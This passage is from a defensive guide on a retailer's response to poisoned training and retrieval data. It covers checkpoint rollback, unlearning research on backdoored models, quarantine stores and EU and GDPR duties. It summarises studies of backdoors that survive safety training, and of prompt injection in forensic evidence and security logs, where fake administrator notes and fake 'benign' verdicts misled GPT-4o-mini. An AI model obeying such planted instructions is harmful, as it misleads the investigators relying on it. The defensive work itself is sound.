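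Deleting version 22 would stop those jobs but destroy the record of what the model trained on. The poisoned shards might be lost too, because these storage systems usually have a clean-up job that removes files no version refers to. Keeping the version and blocking the two files by hash is safer, because training accounts then can't read them through any version. A job that tries to read either file should stop with an error, because if it skips the file and continues, the team will wrongly think the model trained on all of version 22.

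If someone has repacked the shards into larger files, the block won't catch the new files, and engineers will have to search for the individual records. Training machines may also hold local copies, which they can read without going through the central store.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The last clean save is the latest one made before the model read any suspect data. With saves every 1,000 steps and the suspect data first read at step 41,300, that is step 41,000. As a formula, where s is the first suspect step, k is the interval between saves and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

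Last clean save = k × ⌊(s − 1) ÷ k⌋ = 1,000 × ⌊41,299 ÷ 1,000⌋ = 41,000

Subtracting 1 matters only if the model first read the suspect data in the same step as a save. A save made after step 41,000 includes what the model learned in that step, so if the model first read the data in step 41,000, the engineers would have to go back to the save from step 40,000.

If the retailer restarts from step 41,000, it has to repeat 3,000 steps without the two shards, which takes a day and a half. But suppose the engineers later find a false page from the supplier in an earlier shard, which training reached at step 17,300. The last clean checkpoint is then step 17,000, and they have to repeat 27,000 steps, or 13.5 days of training. Before choosing a checkpoint, they should therefore search every shard used so far for the false account number and for anything from the supplier feed.

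The shard names may not be enough to find the first suspect step. If the software mixes records from many shards before each step, the engineers need the log of the order in which it used them. If the retailer started from a model that somebody else had poisoned, none of its own checkpoints will be clean.

The save at 41,000 can also help establish the cause. The engineers resume training from it twice on isolated machines, once with the suspect shards and once with clean replacements, keeping everything else the same. If only the model trained on the suspect shards gives the false bank details, that is strong evidence that those shards are the cause. Repeating both runs with different seeds would guard against a chance result.

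### Comparing the remedies

The retailer can go back to the clean checkpoint, retrain from the beginning, or try to repair the current model through fine-tuning or machine unlearning (adjusting the model to behave as if it had not trained on certain records). The amounts of work below are for the retailer's run. The amount for unlearning is based on the largest budget in the main experiments on poisoned models, 10% of the original training.

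| Remedy | Training steps | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to step 41,000, then resume without the shards | 3,000 | A save from before the poison, and the data order | An earlier shard may also be poisoned |
| Retraining from the start | 44,000 | A complete list of poisoned records or shards | Any record left off the list goes back in |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Varies, often far fewer than retraining | Suitable clean examples | The behaviour may weaken without disappearing |
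| Machine unlearning | Up to 4,400 | The poisoned records | Results vary with the attack and the model |

For the retailer, rollback is the best choice. It takes less work than unlearning would at that budget, and training resumes from weights that the false answers never affected. The engineers also don't have to identify every false answer, because they can leave out both shards, though this also discards the genuine conversations in them. Unlearning becomes more attractive if the poison arrived early in a long run or nobody kept a clean checkpoint.

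All four remedies preserve the evidence if the engineers save the result as a new model, but repairing the model in place destroys that evidence by overwriting the weights from step 44,000.

Fine-tuning has had mixed results. In the 2025 study, further training on ordinary text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly and made it harder to detect. Just after the poisoning, a model sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. A tester with only a rough idea of the trigger could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

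More targeted training, in which the researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, worked better. It cut the attack's success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers could write examples that countered the backdoor because they knew it made the model switch to German. Responders who don't know what a backdoor does can't do this. The paper also cites earlier work at Anthropic in which deliberately implanted backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

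### Unlearning tested on poisoned models

The most direct test of unlearning comes from Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for two models: ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, and others changed the answers for chosen images or for reviews containing a trigger word. They then tried eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used in training. No method removed the effects of all the attacks.

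How well each method worked depended heavily on the attack. When 1,250 of 50,000 training images were poisoned to lower accuracy, the classifier got 69.6% of test images right. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But this usually failed against attacks on chosen images. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training updates for the poisoned examples, worked against those attacks but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance when the attack was on general accuracy. Gradient ascent was also much less successful on GPT-2.

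The paper describes the SCRUB method as failing completely against the attack on general accuracy, but its results table shows an improvement from 69.6% to 84.2%. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on this result. However, "fails" in the title means that the methods fell short of retraining, and some of them helped considerably.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, both of which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with a limited budget may run out of steps before it can undo the change. The change was also almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more clean training may do little to reverse it. The researchers conclude that complete unlearning has to use the poisoned examples themselves. If responders delete those examples early, they may lose the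 means of repairing the model as well as the evidence.

Later work has not overturned this. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", still cites the result as evidence that existing methods often leave the poisoned behaviour in place. *MUBox* (2025) reports more encouraging results for ResNet-18 when the model's owner knows which data is poisoned. One method gave a good balance between removing the effects of false labels and keeping the model accurate. Another lost accuracy when the number of false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *MUBox* concludes that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

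Unlearning may work better than retraining when the list of poisoned records is incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested retraining after manipulating 1% of the training data. Even with 80% of the manipulated records identified and left out, retraining did not remove the harm, because the other 20% were still in the training data. At the retailer, a list with 80% of the 1,076 false answers would leave about 215 in the new training set.

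*Corrective Machine Unlearning* also reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a backdoor called BadNet when given only 10% of the manipulated data. SSD weakens the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. BadNet adds a fixed pattern to images, so a few examples may be enough to identify the weights that respond to it. SSD was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested. In their tests, it failed to remove poison that altered each image differently, even when given all the poisoned examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD for cases where only some of the poisoned data has been identified, which reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results may not carry over to large language models.

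### Testing the repaired model

Responders also need the poisoned examples to check whether a remedy has worked. A common test for unlearning looks for signs that the model was trained on particular records, such as predicting them unusually well. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. Before training, they had added random noise to some examples and saved the noise. After unlearning, the model's responses to the original examples still correlated with that noise, so the model had kept traces that the standard test missed. The researchers could run this check only because they had saved the noise.

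The retailer can use a simpler test, because it knows the false account number and has the refund questions that customers asked. It should first put those questions to the saved poisoned model from step 44,000. If that model gives the false details and the repaired one doesn't, the repair has probably worked for those questions. If both models answer correctly, the questions can't detect the fault, so the repaired model's answers aren't evidence that the repair worked. An engineer who has deleted the shards and the old weights can't tell these two cases apart.

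## Building and running the quarantine store

The retailer now has several things it must keep but never use again: 3 documents, 12 chunks with their embeddings, 4 entries from the refund agent's memory, 2 training shards, and the model weights from step 44,000. It also has a snapshot of its whole document store. If someone puts these in an ordinary shared folder, the company's own software may well find them. A search tool that indexes shared folders would pick up the poisoned pages, and an assistant connected to that tool could start giving out the false bank details again.

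### Keeping AI systems out

The store should deny access to every account by default and admit only named people. The retailer also has to check each way that software normally reaches files.

| Route | How poisoned text could reach an AI system | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawlers | The company's search tool indexes every folder its account can open | A separate storage account that the crawler's login can't reach |
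| Connectors | An assistant linked to email or a shared drive reads a sample that someone attached | A rule that messages give only the evidence identifier |
| Backup restores | An engineer restores the store's files to an ordinary server | Separate backups, encrypted with the store's own keys |
| Training jobs | A job that reads every file in a storage area picks up the shards | No shared storage area, and no access for training accounts |
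| Coding agents | An agent on an analyst's laptop opens any folder the analyst can open | A dedicated machine for evidence, with no agent installed |

Ordinary permissions don't protect against the last route, because the agent works under the analyst's own login. The agent can open the store, and the access log records its reads as the analyst's. For this reason, nobody should be able to open the store as a folder on an everyday laptop.

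Encryption is a second barrier, because a crawler that gets in finds only unreadable data. The manifest should list a hash of each encrypted file as well as the hashes of its contents. Software can then check every night, without a key, that the files haven't changed.

### Keys, locks and named readers

One group should run the storage, and a separate group that can't change the storage should hold the encryption keys, so that an intruder has to break into two systems. Each case should have its own key, which can then be destroyed when the case closes without affecting the others.

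Losing or destroying the only key destroys the evidence. Secret sharing reduces that risk by splitting the key among several people. Suppose the key is 7. The security team picks another number at random, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 12, 17 and 22. The head of security gets the first result, the company's lawyer the second and an outside law firm the third. Any two of them can draw a straight line through their two points and find 7 where x = 0. One person alone has a single point, which fits many lines with different values at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

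Write-once storage stops people from altering or deleting a file before a set date. Some services, such as Amazon's S3, offer both a governance mode, in which an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early, and a compliance mode, in which nobody can. Compliance mode protects better against insiders, but it also stops staff from deleting files stored there by mistake, such as customer records. Because staff can extend a compliance lock but not shorten it, the retailer could lock the evidence for 90 days at a time. The first lock would expire on 13 December 2026, so someone has to be responsible for renewing it.

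The access log should record who read which item, when and why, and be stored on a system that the store's administrators can't alter. It should refer to items only by identifier, because any AI tool that analyses the company's logs would read poisoned text quoted there.

To take anything out of the store, an analyst needs approval from a second person, who sees the list of items, the recipient and the purpose. In a small company, this could be the lawyer. Investigators work on a decrypted copy on the dedicated machine and leave the sealed original unchanged.

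### When a language model reads the evidence

A person can read the 12 chunks in about half an hour, so the retailer doesn't need a language model for that. A model may be useful in larger cases. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using AI to analyse and summarise evidence, and warns in the same framework about attacks on such tools.

Attackers have already tried this. In June 2025, someone uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Its code included plain English meant to persuade AI tools that the file was harmless. Check Point Research examined the malware and reported in *AI Evasion* that the attempt failed.

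Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, had more success attacking an AI system for examining seized devices. Under specific circumstances, text planted on the device was enough to change a conclusion the system reported, make it write content of their choice to the analyst's computer, and make it open network connections, which could warn a suspect. They point out that the damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that can only read can reach a wrong conclusion, but one with network access can also send case material to outsiders, even when working on a copy of the evidence.

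In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often instructions planted in security logs succeed. They used synthetic logs and put the instructions in parts an attacker would control, such as the requested web address. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test had 120 malicious logs. An order to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but a fake note from a security administrator did so for 68% of the logs.

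Summaries were the most vulnerable. One attack imitated the end of the log entry and added a verdict of "benign". In 96% of cases, the resulting summaries left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless. They almost never gave an explicit verdict of "benign", so software that looked for that label would have missed the problem. Labelling the log text as untrusted data reduced the rate only to 75%, and adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 27%.

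The attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the best one, averaged over all attacks and tasks. These rates may differ for newer models. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which marking untrusted text cut the success rate from over 50% to below 2%. But an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so the marker should be random and change with every request.

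These defences deal with planted instructions, but the retailer's false refund pages contain none. If an analyst asks a model to describe the refund procedure in the files, the summary may include the false account number. Breitinger and colleagues note that current defences largely miss false claims, though they also cite a test in which such claims failed. Planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

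If investigators do use a language model, they should follow these rules:

- The model gets no tools. It can't write files, run commands, use the network or remember anything from one case to the next.
- It runs on an isolated machine, with a working copy. A model on the company's own hardware is preferable, because a rented one requires sending the evidence to its provider.
- The evidence goes in as inert data, between random markers and separate from the instructions. Narrow questions are safer than requests for a summary. If the analyst asks for every account number and its position, an ordinary text search can check the answer.
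- A person checks each conclusion against the original passage. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific log fields that support any verdict of "benign".
- Summaries never go into a searchable store. If an analyst saves one on the company wiki and the assistant indexes the wiki, the false number is back in service. Reports that leave the store should refer to "the account number in INC-01-C07" instead of printing it.

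The reviewer should also have both the page as displayed and the text the model received, because white text on a white page is invisible to a reader but appears in the extracted text. People also tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, so Breitinger and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the model gave a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. A general remark that the evidence may be unreliable was not enough.

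### The Python Package Index as a working model

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install shared Python software, has used a quarantine since August 2024. Before that, its administrators mainly responded to malware by deleting the whole project, which they could rarely undo. As PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains, a quarantined project disappears from the index that installation tools read, and its owner can't change it. The files remain, and the owner, security researchers and administrators can see the project's status. Only an administrator can restore the project or delete it.

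PyPI already had a weaker mark, called yanking, which left a release installable. The agent-memory systems that kept returning records marked invalid had the same flaw. Quarantine works because the index enforces it. The Python Enhancement Proposals, which set standards for Python software, now require an index to refuse new uploads to a quarantined project and to offer none of its files. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* lets each index decide who may set or lift the status. Since August 2025, PyPI (2025) has also published each project's status in machine-readable form, so a company with its own copy of the index can apply the same block.

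By the end of December 2024, PyPI's administrators had quarantined about 140 projects, releasing one and removing the rest. The released project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI forbids, so the quarantine wasn't a false alarm. Its owner corrected the problem. Later figures count malware reports instead of quarantines. PyPI processed more than 2,000 reports in 2025, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 (PyPI, 2025). Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, gives a figure of more than 2,800 since the previous year's conference.

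PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how far malicious code can spread when quarantine is delayed. Attackers had modified litellm, a popular package for calling language models, to steal passwords and keys. The quarantine began 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, and by then users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The first report came 72 minutes before the quarantine, so if the download rate was steady, about 56,000 of those downloads happened after the report.

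In the same campaign, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of another package, telnyx. The quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, perhaps because the software had to wait for more reports. Automation helps most when no administrator is awake, and PyPI can risk automatic quarantine because a person can reverse a mistaken one.

Quarantine covers a whole project, so it also blocks the good releases of an established package such as litellm. The retailer's early block on everything from the supplier feed had a similar drawback.

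Poisoned text is harder to quarantine than a software package. Most people install a package by name from one index, so a single change there stops nearly all new installations. The false account number has no such name, and the retailer has to block it separately in the document store, the answer cache and the refund agent's memory.

The other difference is the rate of mistaken quarantines. PyPI's administrators rarely release a project, whereas about 10 of the 22 chunks flagged by the retailer's judge are probably clean. The retailer will release records routinely, so it needs a quick and reliable procedure for doing so.

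### The states of a record

In the *PEP 792* discussion of PyPI's status markers, a commenter pointed out that people might take quarantine as proof that a project is malware. The retailer can avoid this confusion by giving proven cases a separate status.

| State | What it means | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The live system withholds the record, which stays where it was | One specific reason, such as a source shared with a known poisoned record | The on-call engineer, or software |
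| Quarantined | The store has a verified copy, and no AI system can use the record | Matching hashes and a successful test of the block | A security analyst and a second person |
| Confirmed | Investigators have shown that the record is harmful | A false statement checked against company records, or a test in which the record causes the wrong answer | The incident lead and whoever is responsible for the content |
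| Released | The live system can use the record again | An explanation for the original suspicion, and a check of the whole source page | Whoever is responsible for the content, and an analyst who didn't flag it |
| Destroyed | The store no longer has a usable copy | An expired retention period and no duty to keep it longer | The incident lead and a lawyer |

Software may put a record into the first state because a mistake there does little harm. People should make every later decision. "Confirmed" doesn't mean that an attacker planted the record. A released record can become suspected again, and a confirmed one can go back to quarantined if the evidence against it proves unreliable. Each change goes into the custody log as a new line, with the reason.

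One of the innocent chunks that the judge flagged comes from a page about replacing faulty kettles. It tells customers where to send payment for spare parts, and the account number isn't the retailer's.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September, 10:02 | The filter withheld everything from the supplier feed | Suspected |
| 14 September, 14:50 | The judge flagged the chunk because of its account number | Suspected |
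| 14 September, 15:10 | An analyst copied it to the store, and a second person checked the hashes and the block | Quarantined |
| 15 September, 09:30 | The finance team found that the account belongs to the retailer's spare-parts subsidiary | Quarantined |
| 15 September, 11:00 | A reviewer read the whole page, including the extracted text, and the supplier confirmed by phone that it had written it | Quarantined |
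| 15 September, 11:40 | Two people approved the release, and an engineer took the chunk off the filter's list | Released |

The reviewer should take the supplier's phone number from the contract, since an attacker could have changed the one on the page. Before the release, the engineer also checks that the chunk in the live index still matches the hashes in the manifest, because somebody could have edited it while it was out of use.

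The chunk never left the live index, so nobody has to copy text out of the store. The engineer still needs to remove the chunk's hash from any block list, or the supplier's next delivery will fail. The sealed copy stays in the store until the case closes, because it documents the judge's mistake, which an opposing lawyer may ask about.

The page was out of service for 25 hours and 38 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for the finance team, so a current list of every account the company uses would have saved more time than a better judge.

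### Sharing samples with outsiders

An outside investigator may need the poisoned text, and so may a model provider trying to find out why its model followed a planted instruction. Many other recipients need only a description. The Coalition for Secure AI encourages companies to report new attacks to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In its report, the retailer can explain how the false pages got in and leave out the pages themselves.

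When someone needs a sample, the retailer should first agree in writing on who may open it and for how long, and that nobody will put it into a search index or training set. The analyst then makes a working copy without customers' names, hashes it separately and encrypts it. The recipient gets the key by another route, such as a phone call, and sends back the hash of what arrived. Pasting the sample into the provider's ordinary chat service would be a mistake, because the provider might store the conversation or train on it. The provider's security team can arrange a safer way to share the sample.

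A provider trying to reproduce the fault will also want the system prompt and the other chunks the model received. These may contain company secrets, so the second approver has to review the whole package, not only the poisoned pages.

### Destroying the evidence

When the retention period ends, the incident lead and the lawyer check that no one still needs the evidence for a court case, investigation or customer complaint. They then need a list of every copy: the sealed originals, working copies, backups and samples held by outsiders. They can get most of this list from the read and export logs.

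Storage with retention locks usually keeps old versions of each file, so an ordinary delete command may be another soft deletion that only hides the latest version. An engineer has to delete each version by its identifier, then list all versions and save the empty result. The keyholders also destroy the case's key, which makes any forgotten encrypted copy unreadable. With the three-way split, they have to destroy at least two shares and every complete copy of the key assembled for decryption.

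The certificate of destruction should list the items with their hashes, the method, the time, the people involved and the output of the final checks. It can prove what the retailer deleted but not that nobody kept a copy, so everyone who received a sample should confirm in writing that they have destroyed it. The retailer keeps the certificate, the manifest and the custody log unless they contain anything it has to erase.

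### Would hashes and metadata be enough?

A store of harmful material can attract thieves and create legal duties, and some material is illegal for a company to hold at all. PyPI offers a real example of the danger, though with deleted files rather than quarantined ones. According to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026), PyPI keeps about as much deleted data in cold storage as it has live, roughly 36 terabytes. Anyone with a deleted file's direct address can still download it. Attackers have exploited this by deleting their own index entries and sending people links to the files, which still come from a trusted site.

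The retailer could instead keep only the hashes and metadata of its 12 chunks and delete the text. It could still block exact copies, show when each chunk arrived and recognise the original file if the supplier provided it. But nobody could read the false account number, look for reworded copies, rerun the traceback, test whether a repaired model still repeats the false details or correct a wrong decision. If the analysts had kept only hashes of the kettle page and deleted the live copy, the finance team would have had no account number to look up.

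The retailer is better off keeping the full text. The 12 chunks are small, the attacker already has them, and a thief would gain little from false bank details. The snapshot and the chat logs are a much greater liability because they contain confidential pages and customers' messages. They should have stricter access and an earlier review date, and the retailer can cut them down to the relevant parts once investigators agree they no longer need the rest.

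The case for the company keeping a full copy itself is weaker if the records contain working malware or instructions for making a weapon. A thief could use those immediately, and the company may have no staff who can handle them safely. It could keep only the hashes and metadata and give the only full copy to a specialist investigator or the police.

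## Laws that require keeping or deleting the data

Several laws limit the retailer's choice of what to keep. Some prohibit a company from disturbing evidence, others require it to erase personal data, and criminal law prohibits almost everyone from possessing sexual abuse images of children. Two of these duties can apply to the same file.

### Telling the authorities before changing the system

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is normally the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or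 a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

The retailer's support assistant is probably not high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists the areas in which a stand-alone system can qualify, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Answering questions about refunds is not among them, but credit scoring is covered. Suppose the retailer also built a tool that decides which customers may pay in instalments, and a poisoned record leads it to reject everyone from certain neighbourhoods. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*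 (2025) gives a very similar case as an example of a reportable infringement.

Whether the engineers may remove that record at once depends on how the ban is read. Read literally, it covers only investigations, and taking a harmful record out of use is corrective action, which the same article requires without delay. Under the draft guidance's broader reading, the authorities must be notified before any change that could hinder their assessment. The guidance lists factors to consider, including configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. The draft isn't binding, and its list ends with a placeholder for more factors.

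The draft doesn't discuss poisoned data, but its factors suggest how the response described in earlier sections would fare.

| Step | Does it alter the system? | How to protect the later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing a copy of the data | No | Leave the original copy sealed |
| Read-time filter | Arguably, as a configuration change | Save the old settings and log what the filter withholds |
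| Removing records and rebuilding the index | Yes | Notify first, and keep the old index |
| Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint | Yes, if it overwrites the current weights or data | Notify first, and save the result as a new model |
| Letting log rotation continue | Yes, if it deletes relevant logs | Suspend it |

Under both readings, the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a form for it. If the retailer has filled in its company details beforehand, it can send a first notice within minutes, around the time the engineer switches on the filter. It would be hard to justify leaving a discriminatory tool running for two weeks while lawyers perfect the report.

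Someone has to remember to send the notice. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, legal and compliance staff are only informed about the technical investigation. That is too late for a high-risk system, because Article 73 restricts the investigation itself. The retailer should change "informed" to "consulted" in its own version.

If the retailer had bought the scoring tool, it would be a deployer, and the main duties would fall on the vendor as the provider. A deployer has to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the retailer. The two companies should agree in their contract who preserves what, since the vendor may hold the model while the retailer holds the poisoned record.

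### When the duty begins

A few days before the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, the European Union postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

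The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for one group of regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so it is difficult to say who has to report before December 2027. The European Union also exempted systems already on the market from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the new dates, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A scoring tool that the retailer launched in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore never come under Article 73.

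A cautious provider would follow the article now anyway. Preserving the old state before changing it takes little effort, and the retailer has other reasons to do so.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't ban them from altering the system. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, report that OpenAI disclosed July's Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. They argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

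The Act's rules on logs are also postponed. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The retailer's earlier problem, a complaint on the tenth day when retrieval logs last 7 days, wouldn't arise if those logs were kept for six months. At 18 megabytes a day, six months of chunk identifiers and scores would take up about 3.3 gigabytes. But Article 12 doesn't mention chunk identifiers, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to trace an answer to a poisoned record.

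### When a customer asks for deletion

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, including the right to erasure in Article 17. People can ask a company to erase their personal data on several grounds, such as that the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay and tell the person within one month what it has done. It can extend this deadline by two months for complex requests.

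The right has exceptions. A company may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. "To the extent" matters a great deal here. Consider three requests to the retailer after the incident:

- A customer who received the false bank details and lost money asks the retailer to erase the conversation. The retailer will probably need it to settle who owes what, so it can refuse for now. It has to explain why and tell her that she can complain to the regulator.
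- A customer who asked about delivery times on the same day makes the same request. His conversation is in the snapshot only because the engineer copied everything, so the exception is much weaker.
- The holder of the false account asks the retailer to erase the number. If the holder is a person, the number is personal data, but the retailer needs it for a claim against whoever planted it.

The second request, to delete a customer's conversation, may be the hardest to handle technically. If the engineer stored the logs as one file with one hash, removing a conversation changes the hash, and nobody can then show that the rest is untouched. The engineer can avoid this by hashing each conversation with its own random value and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. When a customer's request succeeds, the engineer destroys that conversation and its random value but keeps the hash, so every other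 conversation can still be verified against the tree's original root.

Write-once storage can also prevent a required deletion. The retailer's lock in compliance mode runs until 13 December, and nobody can delete the file before then. If the customer makes his deletion request on 20 September, the retailer must answer by 20 October. The retailer should either keep customers' messages in governance mode or encrypt each conversation with its own key and destroy that key in place of deleting the file. A regulator may want proof that no copy of the key survives. Soft deletion isn't enough, because Chakraborttii and colleagues could read soft-deleted embeddings back from disk.

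### Restriction as a legal form of quarantine

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person require a company to restrict the processing of their data, which closely resembles quarantine. The company may keep the data but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for important public interests. It must tell the person before lifting the restriction.

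Article 4 defines restriction as marking stored data to limit its future processing. Marking alone would not be enough in the agent-memory systems that ignored the marks. Recital 67, part of the law's explanatory introduction, gives more useful examples: moving the data to another system, making it unavailable to users, or taking it off a website. It also says that automated systems should use technical means to prevent further processing and changes. A quarantine store with a tested block would fit that description well.

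But restriction is a right of the person concerned, and it applies in four situations:

1. The person disputes the data's accuracy, and the company is checking it.
2. The processing is unlawful, but the person prefers restriction to erasure.
3. The company no longer needs the data, but the person needs it for a legal claim.
4. The person has objected to the processing, and the company is working out whether its own reasons prevail.

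The first situation could arise because the refund agent copied the false account number into 9 customer records. A customer who disputes the entry can have it restricted while staff check it, which stops the agent from using it but preserves the evidence. The third situation helps a customer who wants the retailer to keep the conversation that cost her money, even though the retailer's own schedule calls for deleting it.

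A company can't justify keeping data just by labelling it restricted. When the retailer quarantines personal data on its own initiative, it still needs a legal basis, a purpose and an end date. It should write these down for each kind of data in quarantine, because a document with a false account number needs a different justification from a folder of customers' messages.

Those 9 records may also create a reporting duty. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data through a breach of security. If the retailer concludes that this happened, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the customers at risk. Even if it doesn't have to notify the regulator, it has to document the facts, the effects and its response, so the custody log is useful here too.

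### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In a recent copyright case, the need to keep evidence conflicted with routine deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations.

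On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts provided for no data retention.

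OpenAI objected that the order went far beyond the dispute. It argued that it had promised users it would delete these conversations, that most of them had nothing to do with newspapers, and that nobody had shown the deleted ones were more relevant than those it still had. It also cited the engineering work involved and foreign privacy laws. Individual users tried and failed to join the case to protect their conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

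Foreign laws made it harder for OpenAI to comply with the order. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU and member-state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify by itself. A company can still invoke the exception for legal claims, but it must then show that it needs the particular data, which is hard to do for every deleted conversation of every user. OpenAI complied while it contested the order. It stored the data separately under a legal hold (a duty to keep material because of litigation) and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

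The parties eventually agreed to end the arrangement. A court order of 9 October 2025 ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged.

Much of the publishers' evidence came instead from conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI would first remove identifying details. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that matched certain search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. A sample works well for measuring how often ChatGPT repeats articles, but it would be a poor fit for the retailer's case because each affected customer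 has a separate loss to prove.

The retailer can narrow the hold as the facts become clear. In the almost 55 hours between the delivery of the false pages and the block, the assistant answered about 165,000 questions, including about 1,650 on refunds. The retailer should keep all of these conversations at first, since other topics may also be affected. Once the traceback is complete, it can propose to the other side that it keep the refund conversations and anything else that used a poisoned chunk, and delete the rest on its usual schedule. It should get the other side's agreement in writing before deleting anything.

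### Images that nobody may keep

The earlier advice to copy data first does not apply to child sexual abuse material. In most countries it is a crime to possess such images, whatever the purpose, and a forensic copy is another illegal image. Developers of image models can acquire these images unknowingly when they download pictures from the web in bulk.

LAION-5B, a list of almost 6 billion captions and image addresses, is the best-documented case. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he suspected 3,226 entries of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside bodies had validated 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, which is far too few to find by sampling.

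The work had to proceed without anyone at Stanford looking at the pictures:

1. LAION had already published a score for each entry that predicted how likely the image was to be unsafe. Thiel used it to select candidates.
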